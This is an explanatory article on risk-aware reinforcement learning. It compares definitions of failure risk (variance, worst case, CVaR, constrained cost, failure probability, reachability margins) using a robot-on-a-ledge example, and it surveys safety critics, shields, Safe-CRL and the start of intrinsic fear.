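# Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Failure-Risk Estimates: Intrinsic Fear, Shielding and Excessive Caution

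## Failure and risk in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It usually maximises average reward, which can be high even if the agent occasionally fails disastrously. Some methods address this by estimating how likely or how near a failure is and using the estimate to change what the agent does. Intrinsic fear subtracts the estimated danger from the reward, while shields and learned safety filters block or replace risky actions. These methods can prevent failures, but they can also keep an agent away from behaviour that was safe enough, so that it does its task badly or not at all. The outcome depends a good deal on what the designer means by risk. Researchers use that word for several quantities, and which of two policies counts as riskier can depend on the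 quantity chosen.

### Basic terms

The agent's world is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to a state where the task ends, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards unless $\gamma = 1$. An optimal policy, in the ordinary sense, has the highest expected return.

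The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. An agent that knew it could pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates this function from experience. After each step, it forms a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that target. The estimates fit in a table for small problems, but for large ones a neural network supplies them, and the combination is called a deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN usually trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps in which new entries replace old ones.

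The agent also has to explore, since it cannot learn the value of actions that it never takes. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise picks the action that the agent currently estimates to be best. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most such rules do not account for danger. An agent following one chooses random actions in the same way next to a cliff as in an open field.

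### The ledge example

Suppose a robot has to walk to a charger. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the charger and −1 for each step, with no discounting. It can go along a ledge in 4 steps, each with a 1% chance of a fall that ends the episode, or take an inland detour of 10 steps with no risk of falling. It can also pace back and forth on the ledge, or step inland from the ledge safely. The fall is the failure state, a state that the designer wants the agent never, or almost never, to enter.

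The detour always returns 20 − 10 = 10. A successful crossing of the ledge returns 16, and a fall on the first, second, third or fourth step returns −1, −2, −3 or −4. The Q-values can be calculated backwards from the charger. With one ledge step to go, the robot receives −1 for the step and reaches the charger 99% of the time, so the step is worth 0.99 × 20 − 1 = 18.80. One step earlier the value is 0.99 × 18.80 − 1 = 17.61, then 16.44, and at the start 15.27. The chance of falling during the crossing is $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.94%.

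With enough experience, an ordinary reinforcement learner therefore takes the ledge and falls about once in every 25 crossings. Whether that is acceptable depends on facts not included in the numbers, such as how much the robot costs and whether anyone is standing underneath.

### Why a penalty for failure falls short

The obvious remedy is a large negative reward for falling, which works up to a point. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in 2005), acknowledge that an optimal policy will then generally avoid failure states.

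But a penalty has no effect on the agent until the agent has received it. In the ledge example, there is a 45% chance that the first 20 crossings all succeed. During that time, the robot's estimate for the ledge climbs towards 16, whatever penalty the designer has set for a fall. Then the robot falls, and it must fall repeatedly before its estimates reflect how often falls occur. García and Fernández conclude that an agent without outside knowledge cannot completely avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment, because random exploration has to visit a bad state before the agent can learn that it is bad. This hardly matters in a simulator, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that simulators would prove inadequate for tasks that involve people and that training would move into the real world, where it matters a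 lot. Even repeated failures may not teach a DQN to keep avoiding them, because the network can forget old failures once they leave the replay buffer. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) set out to solve this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. With the numbers above, the robot switches to the detour once the penalty for a fall exceeds about 134. It would still take the ledge with a penalty of 100, which is five times the value of the charger. If the chance of a slip were 0.5% per step instead of 1%, the switching point would rise to about 284. If instead the detour took 20 steps rather than 10, it would rise to about 388. A designer who does not know the slip rate, or who wants to use one penalty for many different maps, therefore cannot tell in advance what effect a given penalty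 will have. Ray and colleagues make this complaint in general terms, saying that nobody can check before running the algorithm which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything.

Geibel and Wysotzki raise two further objections. With a penalty, the designer still does not know how likely failure is, and so cannot directly impose a limit such as "at most one run in a hundred". It may also be wrong to include some harms in the return. In their example, a chemical plant's return is its yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to reflect the harm from an explosion when human lives are at stake.

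### Changing the reward or restricting the actions

One way to make an agent more cautious is to change the quantity it maximises, for example by adding a penalty for falling or for merely being near the edge. The agent can still take any action, and it will take a dangerous one if the reward is high enough, if its estimates are wrong, or if its exploration rule happens to select that action.

The other place is the set of actions. A component outside the agent can remove "step on to the ledge" from the robot's options, or replace it with a step inland. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) work this way, and they do not need to change the reward. The restriction holds from the first step of training, provided the component already has the knowledge it needs.

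García and Fernández give a reason for keeping danger out of the Q-values. Q-values that include caution no longer express the true long-term value of an action, and a policy built on them may be overly pessimistic. In the ledge example, a penalty of 200 lowers the value of the ledge from 15.27 to 7.39. The second number alone doesn't show whether the route is fairly safe with a poor payoff or lucrative with a dangerous drop. Restriction avoids this mixing but depends entirely on how well the restricting component estimates the danger. If it overestimates the danger, the agent can't use the ledge, however profitable it is.

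### Rival meanings of risk

Both kinds of intervention need a definition of risk. The table applies the main ones to the two routes.

| Quantity | Ledge | Detour | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 15.27 | 10 | Ledge |
| Variance of return | 12.99 | 0 | Depends on the weight given to variance |
| Worst-case return | −4 | 10 | Detour |
| Average of the worst 5% of returns | 1.43 | 10 | Detour |
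| Average of the worst 50% of returns | 14.54 | 10 | Ledge |
| Failure probability (also the expected cost, at 1 per fall) | 3.94% | 0% | Ledge under a 5% limit, detour under a 1% limit |

**Variance** measures how widely returns scatter around their average. The usual criterion subtracts a multiple of it from the expected return, $E(R) - k\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Here the robot keeps to the ledge when $k$ is below about 0.41. A related approach applies an exponential function to the return before averaging, which is nearly equivalent when the function's parameter is small. Variance suits some jobs well. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) defends it for manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want a single parameter they can interpret.

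Variance is an odd measure of danger because it counts good surprises as heavily as bad ones. If the charger gave a reward of 10 or 30 with equal probability, the harmless detour would have a variance of 100. Variance can also miss danger completely. Geibel and Wysotzki studied a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the return depends only on how closely the controller keeps the outflow to an ideal rate, and failure means that the tank level leaves its permitted range. A controller that always chooses the ideal outflow gets the best possible return in every run, with zero variance, whatever happens to the level. When they ran an existing algorithm with an adjustable degree of risk aversion on this task, changing the degree made no difference to what it learned.

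**The worst case** is the lowest return that a policy can produce. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that expected value can mislead and proposed maximising the worst case instead. García and Fernández reproduce his example, in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while another has $310 + 2\gamma$ for both. Most people would presumably prefer the second policy, which lowers the expected return by 1 but raises the worst case by 266.

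Heger's learning rule, Q-hat-learning, replaces the old estimate with the smaller of the old estimate and the new target:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

The estimate can only fall, so after one slip from the ledge the robot's estimate for that step stays low permanently, and it would be just as low if slips happened once in a billion steps. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the criterion typically too restrictive. García and Fernández report a 2003 test by Gaskett of Q-hat-learning in a simulated world with a cliff and some randomness, where its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's compromise, which blends the best and the worst next action in the target, was about as pessimistic at an even blend, although the agent now reached the goal in some cases. Heger had also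 proposed a softer version that disregards bad outcomes with a combined probability below some level, which would include every fall from the ledge if the level were set at 5%.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. It is the most common risk measure, in the sense of a number that summarises the bad end of the distribution of returns. The designer picks a fraction, and CVaR is the average return over that worst fraction of outcomes. *R2L* (2025) writes it as

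$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return at the $u$-th point of the distribution, counted from the bottom. On the ledge, falls fill 3.94 of the worst 5 percentage points and successful crossings, at 16 each, fill the other 1.06. The average is 1.43, far below the detour's 10. Widen the fraction to 50% and the falls drown among successes, for an average of 14.54. The preference flips at a fraction of about 12%, and nothing in the example picks out one side of that line as correct.

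According to *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), CVaR also equals the expected return when an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to one over the fraction. A fraction of 5% sounds moderate but is strongly pessimistic, because the multiplier is 20 and the robot evaluates the ledge as though it fell in 79% of crossings.

Value at risk, the 5% point of the distribution, is 16 on the ledge because fewer than 5% of crossings end in a fall, so it does not reflect the danger of falling. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) criticises value at risk for not measuring the losses beyond its cut-off. Many papers, including *Return Capping* (2025), write CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. This is correct for continuous distributions, but on the ledge every return is at or below 16, so this formula would give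 15.27, the ordinary expected return.

Learning a policy that optimises CVaR also takes many runs. The standard gradient method learns only from the worst fraction of them, as *Return Capping* explains, which at a 5% level is one run in twenty. The best policy may also depend on both the agent's current state and the reward it has collected so far, in which case the algorithm has to track that reward too.

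When applied to the return, variance, worst case and CVaR do not distinguish a fall from other causes of a bad return. If the inland detour took 25 steps, it would return −5, which is lower than the return from the worst possible fall. The worst-case criterion, the most cautious of these measures, would then send the robot along the ledge. Ray and colleagues object on similar grounds that return-based risk measures conflate how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it.

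**Expected cost under a limit** separates the two. A constrained MDP has one or more cost functions in addition to the reward, each with its own limit. The agent maximises expected return among the policies whose expected total cost stays within every limit. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost of the ledge is 0.0394. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing such agents, was introduced with the example of a self-driving car. With an ordinary reward, the designer sets the penalty for a collision in advance, without knowing what collision rate will result. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the penalty until the car meets it. On the ledge, an algorithm with a 1% limit would raise the penalty above 134.

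The cost can also count something other than failures, such as steps on the ledge. The expected cost is then 3.94 steps, and the limit has to be a number of steps. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its average, so it addresses the bad tail of safety costs rather than of returns. This is much stricter than limiting the average. For the worst 5% of runs to average no more than 0.05 falls, the overall chance of a fall must be at most 0.25%.

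García and Fernández list weaknesses that constraints do not remove. The right limit is hard to choose, and a limit on an average does not stop the agent from doing something fatal in the short term. An algorithm that adjusts a penalty based on the measured collision rate also still needs collisions to occur in order to estimate that rate.

**The probability of entering an error state** is Geibel and Wysotzki's definition, and it is the one closest to everyday usage. They mark certain states as error states (failure states, in the terms used here; Lipton and colleagues say catastrophe states) and define the risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ as the chance of ever reaching one from there:

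$$\rho^\pi(x) = P(\exists i:\; x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of error states. The definition does not refer to the reward, but the failure probability is still easy to learn with familiar tools because it is an expected return. Suppose an episode incurs a cost of 1 exactly once if it ends in an error state, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the average total cost per episode is the probability of failure. An agent can therefore learn a Q-function for danger alongside the one for reward, from the same experience.

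Geibel and Wysotzki wanted the highest return among policies that stay below a risk threshold $\omega$, rather than the lowest possible failure probability. Their algorithm maximises the weighted sum $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the expected return and $\rho$ is the failure probability. It begins at $\xi = 0$, which gives the safest policy it can find, and raises $\xi$ in small steps until the failure probability of some state exceeds the threshold. In the ledge example, the robot starts on the detour and moves to the ledge when $\xi$ passes 0.0075. The algorithm accepts this change with a threshold of 5% but returns to the detour with a threshold of 1%.

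Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on a grid of 36 cells with error states along two edges, where the agent slipped in a wrong direction 21% of the time. With a risk threshold of $\omega = 0.13$, the safest policy kept every ordinary cell within the threshold and had an average value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the threshold in two cells. On the tank task, with a permitted failure probability of 10%, their controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.02 over ten training runs, against 0.0484 for an earlier, mostly analytical method. At the same limit, a version that could not observe the tank level did worse than the analytical method, with a deviation of 0.0622. Both problems are small, and Geibel and Wysotzki call the algorithm a heuristic, without a general guarantee of convergence.

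One of their results weakens the case against penalties. If reward and risk share the same discount factor, maximising the weighted sum yields the same optimal policies as adding a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. A $\xi$ of 0.0075 corresponds to the penalty of 134 mentioned earlier. With a separate risk estimate, the algorithm can compare the failure probability with a threshold and correct the penalty, whereas a designer with only a penalty would have to guess. The estimate does not make training safer because, as García and Fernández note, the agent must visit error states repeatedly to learn the failure probability this way.

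Under a hard threshold, choosing between routes at random can earn more than committing to one. With a limit of 2%, a robot that must commit to one of the two routes has to take the detour, which earns 10. A robot that chose the ledge at random in 51% of episodes would earn 12.68 on average and fail in 2% of all episodes, which is still within the limit. The best policies in constrained problems are often random in this way. Geibel and Wysotzki ruled out such policies for efficiency and predictability, which seems reasonable for controlling a chemical plant.

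**Distance to failure** measures how close a state is to failure instead of how probable failure is. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which a short enough sequence of steps can lead to a failure state. They assume that a good policy rarely visits such states. On the ledge, every position is one step from a fall, and so is the starting point, since the first step can already go wrong. For environments with randomness, a footnote in their paper instead defines distance as the lowest average time to reach the failure state. On the ledge that is 100 steps if the robot keeps pacing, because each step has a 1% chance of a fall. So with a cut-off of five steps, for example, the whole ledge is dangerous under the first definition and none of it is under the second.

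Control engineers more often measure distance physically, as a safety margin that is positive outside the set of failure states and negative inside it. Physical distance alone can be misleading because momentum also matters. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. A safe controller also has to avoid states from which no action can prevent the fall, even if they are still some way from the edge.

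### The meanings that explicit risk estimates use

Methods that estimate failure explicitly draw mostly on the last two definitions. They need a number for a particular state or action while the agent is acting, and a failure probability or a distance to failure provides one more directly than a summary of whole-episode returns. Intrinsic fear uses closeness to failure, measured in steps. Learned safety critics estimate the failure probability of an action, and shields that tolerate some risk compare such a probability with a threshold. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to failure instead of to the return, forbidding any action after which the environment could force a failure. Since the environment can produce a slip at any moment, such a shield, if it models slips, would forbid the ledge whether the probability of slipping were 1% per step or one in a billion.

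Even the failure probability can't be calculated without specifying what the agent will do next. After the robot's first successful step on the ledge, its chance of falling is zero if it steps inland and 2.97% if it carries on to the charger. If it paces, the chance is 63% after a hundred steps and approaches certainty as it continues. A method that assumes the robot will act as safely as possible from then on can let it proceed, while one that assumes aimless wandering will treat the same position as almost certain to end in a fall.

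## Estimating how likely or how near failure is

Estimates of danger depend on assumptions about the agent's later behaviour. For example, entering the ledge has a failure probability of 1% if the robot then steps inland, 3.94% if it walks on to the charger, and 100% if it paces along the ledge for ever. If the designer has a model of the environment, a program can calculate the failure probability directly. Without a model, the agent can learn from experience either this probability or a different quantity, how close it will come to failure.

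### Calculating failure probability from a known model

For an MDP with known transition probabilities, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define two values for each state:

$$V_{\min}(s) = \inf_{\pi} P^{\pi}(s \to \Phi), \qquad V_{\max}(s) = \sup_{\pi} P^{\pi}(s \to \Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of failure states, and the arrow means reaching it at any later time. The minimum and maximum failure probabilities are the lowest and highest that any policy can achieve from $s$.

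Dynamic programming finds both by working backwards from the failures. The program gives every failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then sweeps through the other states again and again, replacing each value with the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For the minimum it uses the action with the lowest average:

$$V_{\min}(s) \leftarrow \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

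Each sweep uses the action with the lowest chance of failure to compute the minimum and the action with the highest chance to compute the maximum. After $n$ sweeps, the values are the lowest and highest achievable chances of failing within $n$ steps.

Every position on the ledge has a minimum of 0%, because the robot can safely step inland. Entering the ledge has a minimum of 1%, because the robot may slip on the way in. The maximum for a ledge position is 1% after one sweep and 1.99% after two. It passes 99% at sweep 459 and approaches 100% with further sweeps. Even the starting point has a maximum of 100%, since the robot could walk to the ledge and pace there.

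Neither value predicts how likely the robot is to fall. A minimum of 0 means that the robot can avoid a fall, but it may still fall if it acts poorly. The maximum is 1 in almost any place from which the robot can reach something dangerous, so it does little to distinguish between these places.

The calculation also needs a complete model and a manageable number of states. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the program has to divide them into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables make 10 billion cells. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit of related grid methods at about five continuous variables.

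### Learning a safety critic

A safety critic does without the model and learns from the agent's own steps. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs with the equation

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\, E\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. The factor $1 - I(s)$ removes everything after a failure, so the agent pays the cost of 1 only once. With a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ of 1, the score is the failure probability, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, point out.

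Suppose there is no discounting, and the critic scores entering the ledge at 0.02 and the next step along it at 0.05. The robot enters the ledge without slipping. Because it did not start in a failure state, the target is the score of the next step, 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.023. If the robot had slipped, the next state would have been a failure state with a score of 1, and the estimate would have risen to 0.118. The robot slips on one entry in a hundred, so once the score for the next step has settled at its correct value of 0.0297, the score for entering the ledge settles around 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0297 = 0.0394. On larger problems, a neural network supplies the scores, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the target.

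That result assumes that the robot keeps walking to the charger. Ordinary Q-learning computes its target from the best next action, but this critic uses whichever action the policy chooses, so its scores depend on how the agent behaves. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on old runs, from when the agent acted almost at random, will score even a careful step as dangerous because reckless steps followed it. They therefore train the critic on runs of a policy that is not allowed to take actions scoring above the risk threshold.

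The remedy makes the estimate circular, which produces odd results near the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, the filter sends the robot inland from the first position on the ledge, because walking the remaining three steps has a 2.97% probability of failure. But if the robot is going to turn inland, entering the ledge has only a 1% probability of failure, so the filter permits it. The robot then steps onto the ledge, turns round and takes the detour, running a 1% risk for no benefit. It will presumably keep doing this until its task policy learns that the move earns no reward.

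### What discounting does to the estimate

Srinivasan and colleagues use a discount factor to limit how far back from a failure the warning spreads. With a factor of 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps away scores $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, the same as a 13.5% chance of failing on the next step. The score therefore combines how likely a failure is with how near it is.

Hsu and colleagues mention that the discount factor can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The critic's score is then the probability that the agent fails before the episode stops at random. This random stop comes after 10 steps on average with a factor of 0.9, and after 100 with a factor of 0.99. The table gives the resulting scores for entering the ledge.

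| Behaviour after entering the ledge | No discounting | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps inland | 1% | 0.99% | 0.9% |
| Walks on to the charger | 3.94% | 3.84% | 3.05% |
| Paces for ever | 100% | 49.7% | 8.3% |

Discounting hardly affects the score for the crossing, which takes only four steps. For pacing, failure is certain, but discounting lowers the score to 8.3%, so a 10% risk threshold would allow it.

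A discounted score is never above the true failure probability, so any error is towards too little caution. A designer can compensate with a stricter threshold, but this can make the agent too cautious about immediate risks. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps scores 0.5%. A threshold low enough to catch it would also forbid any action with an immediate risk above 0.6%, including a single step on the ledge.

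Designers accept these distortions because the undiscounted equation can have more than one solution. If the robot stays parked inland forever, the equation reduces to $Q = Q$, which any number satisfies. If a critic's initial score there were 0.3, updates would leave it unchanged. With a factor of 0.9, the equation becomes $Q = 0.9\,Q$, which only 0 satisfies. More generally, discounting makes the update a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) addresses the problem differently, using the fact that safety is a yes-or-no property. The fear model in intrinsic fear also avoids the problem, since it only predicts whether a failure will follow within a set number of steps.

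### Safety margins and reachability

Control engineers usually start from a safety margin $g(s)$. On the ledge, this could be the distance to the drop in metres, with a negative value after a fall. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis uses such a margin to find the states from which a controller can stay out of the failure set forever.

An ordinary return would add the margins up, which gives the wrong answer. Consider one run with margins of 3, 1, −1, 4 and 5 metres and another with a steady 2 metres at each of its five steps. The sums are 12 and 10, so an agent that maximised the sum would prefer the run that went over the edge. Wide margins later cannot undo a fall, so the analysis looks at the smallest margin of each run instead, which is −1 for the first and 2 for the second. *CrossSafe*, a study of safety filters that can serve more than one kind of robot, gives the corresponding equation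 for an agent that acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

The value of a state is thus the smaller of its own margin and the best value the agent can reach next. If the only path ahead has margins of 3, 2, 0.5, 2 and 3 metres, the values along it are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3, because the agent must pass through the narrow point from either of the first two states.

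This equation, too, can have many solutions. For a robot standing still 2 metres from the edge it reads $V = \min\{2, V\}$, and a value of −5 satisfies it as well as 2 does. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the ambiguity with a discounted version:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

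The episode stops at the current step with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case only the current margin counts. Otherwise it continues, and the smallest margin from this step onwards counts. This makes the update a contraction, so Q-learning can use the right-hand side as its target in place of reward plus discounted future value. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far too many to compute on a grid.

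The discount causes errors here too. Suppose a car without brakes rolls towards a cliff at 1 metre per step, and its margin is −1 once it has gone over. The true value is −1 however far away the car is, because nothing can save it. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted value is −0.10 at 3 metres from the edge and +0.31 at 4 metres, so a doomed car 4 metres away counts as safe. With a factor of 0.99, the first such mistake occurs at 13 metres. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the discounted solution approaches the true one as the factor approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues note that their own method for reaching a target safely is guaranteed to err on the cautious side, but that the version of Fisac and colleagues is not. In later theoretical work, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the insertion of the discount ad hoc,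 and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted formulations change the original meaning of reachability.

Taking the maximum over actions assumes that the agent will do its best to avoid failure from now on, as the minimum failure probability also does. This is optimistic for an agent that is pursuing reward, and it is sound only if something will take over and steer the agent away from failure in time.

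Handling chance requires a further assumption. Engineers often treat slips and gusts as the moves of an opponent trying to minimise the smallest margin. Entering the ledge then gets a negative value, so the ledge is ruled out however rare slips are, as with a worst-case shield. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form that keeps the opponent but averages over any randomness the opponent does not control. If slips belong to that randomness and have a 1% chance of happening, and the margin is 0.5 metres on the ledge and −1 after a fall, the average next value is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.485, so the ledge looks safe. Neither value gives the probability of a slip.

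Learned estimates also lack some of the certainty that made reachability analysis attractive. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a good estimate takes many samples and that networks can forget what they have learned, which makes it hard to guarantee safety within a limited number of attempts.

### Calibration, and why distance is not probability

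A risk threshold of 5% is accurate only if actions with a score of 5% lead to failure 5% of the time. An estimator is calibrated if its scores match the failure rates at every level. To check this, a designer can group actions with similar scores, run the policy onward from each action, and count the failures. The check is slow when failures are rare. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000, measuring it with a typical relative error of 10% takes around 100,000 runs. The result also applies only to the policy used in the runs, and a policy that is still learning will soon behave differently.

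Some critics are deliberately uncalibrated. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions already in the data. The critic then tends to overestimate the failure probability, especially for actions it has little experience of. This is a reasonable precaution while an agent explores, but an action with a true failure probability of 2% may get a score of 6%, and a 5% threshold would then rule it out.

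Even a calibrated critic can be wrong about individual cases. Suppose half of all ledges are dry, with a 0.5% chance of a slip per step, and half are wet, with a 5% chance, and the robot cannot tell them apart. A four-step crossing fails 2% of the time on a dry ledge and 18.5% of the time on a wet one. A critic that scores every crossing at 10.3% is perfectly calibrated, since that is the average failure rate. But under a 5% limit, it would keep the robot off all ledges, including the dry ones, whose actual risk is below the limit.

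Suppose a robot is ten times as likely to slip on a wet ledge as on a dry one. It is equally close to the drop on both, and one slip would make it fall from either, so any cut-off based on its distance from failure must allow both ledges or forbid both. Only an estimator that observes the wetness, or some sign of it, can distinguish them, and it has to express the difference as a probability.

Distance has an advantage in learning, however, because the margin shrinks with every step towards the edge, while a critic that learns only from a failure flag gets nothing but zeros until the first fall. But someone has to supply the margin for every state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues list knowledge of all the unsafe states among the assumptions of Fisac and colleagues' method, and that knowledge may be hard to get for a robot that works from camera images.

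### Learning from a one-bit failure signal

At the other extreme, the only information an agent receives about danger may be whether the episode ended in failure. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, studied how to use that information in contrastive reinforcement learning, which teaches an agent to reach goals without a hand-written reward. The program pairs a state and action from a stored run with a place the agent reached later in the same run, after a randomly drawn delay that averages 100 steps. A network learns to score this pair higher than pairs with places from other runs, and the policy then picks actions that score highly when paired with its goal.

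A fall ends the run, so there are no later steps for a random delay to land on. If only 10 steps remain before the fall, the delay lands within them 9.6% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{10} = 0.096$. Li and colleagues call this fraction the survival mass. The standard method ignores it and gives the 10 remaining steps the same total weight as the hundreds of steps in a run without a fall. The 10 steps therefore count about 10.5 times as much as they should, and this factor grows as the action gets closer to the fall.

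Li and colleagues trace two kinds of bad behaviour to this bias. Early in training, most stored runs are short and end in falls, and repeatedly learning from them can trap the agent in the same behaviour. An agent may also learn to rush to its goal and fall as soon as it arrives.

Safe-CRL weights each training example by its survival mass $Z$. It also trains a small network to predict $Z for any action, using yes-or-no examples of whether a run outlasted a randomly drawn delay. When the policy chooses an action, Safe-CRL adds $\log Z$ to the action's score. Apart from one factor of $\gamma$, $1 - Z$ is the same discounted failure probability that a safety critic estimates. It is based on how the agent behaved in the stored runs, including runs by earlier and clumsier policies.

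The test consisted of 12 simulated tasks for simple vehicles, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Li and colleagues made the ground slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints to make falls common. They trained both methods with five random seeds and limited each episode to 1,000 steps. The table shows average results for five of the tasks, with the standard method first and Safe-CRL second.

| Task | Steps survived | Steps at goal | Episodes that reached the goal |
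|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 111.8 → 646.5 | 8.2 → 474.1 | 30.8% → 66.7% |
| Humanoid Goal | 145.7 → 386.3 | 22.2 → 266.4 | 60.9% → 78.5% |
| Ant Goal | 422.1 → 910.8 | 276.8 → 684.0 | 87.2% → 81.0% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 425.6 → 785.2 | 215.6 → 314.5 | 56.1% → 46.0% |
| Point Goal | 555.1 → 631.5 | 1.94 → 1.98 | 81.6% → 83.0% |

Average survival and average time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks, though time at the goal rose only slightly in three of them. The share of episodes that reached the goal fell in five tasks, all with the ant. Li and colleagues argue that the ant did not simply trade success for safety, because it still spent more time at its goal in those tasks. That is a fair defense if the aim is to stay at the goal, but the safer ant in the Cross Maze did worse at simply reaching it.

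Most of the improvement came from using the danger estimate to choose actions. In a comparison on Humanoid Goal with smaller networks and three seeds, the standard method spent 13.8 steps at the goal. Weighting the training examples raised this to 28.3, adding $\log Z$ alone raised it to 288.7, and both together gave 297.0. When Li and colleagues trained $Z$ with step-by-step updates like those of a safety critic instead of yes-or-no examples, performance dropped substantially on Car Goal and Humanoid Goal but stayed competitive on the ant tasks they tried.

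They did not test calibration directly. On the four humanoid tasks, predicted survival mass rose during training along with observed survival time, so the estimate follows the trend, but its values could still be wrong. One known error is that the program counts a random delay as survival if it runs past the episode's time limit without a fall. This applies to about 60% of delays 50 steps before the limit. The estimate can therefore be too optimistic for states that the agent tends to visit late in an episode.

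## Intrinsic fear: lowering the reward near danger

Intrinsic fear builds its danger estimate into the values the agent learns by penalizing the agent for entering states that look dangerous, whereas Safe-CRL uses its estimate mainly to pick actions. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to remedy forgetting in deep Q-networks, and the 2018 revision added two theorems and two more Atari games.

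### How a deep Q-network forgets

An agent that keeps its Q-values in a table stores a separate number for each state and action. Once it has learned that a certain step is fatal, the number for that step stays the same until the agent takes it again. A neural network's estimates all depend on the same weights, so an update that improves the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

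This does little harm while failures are common, because training keeps correcting the estimates near them, but it becomes a problem once the agent rarely fails. Lipton and colleagues describe a cycle in which training on data with failures produces a safe policy, that policy collects data without failures, and training on the new data produces a policy that fails again. They call this the Sisyphean curse, after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever.

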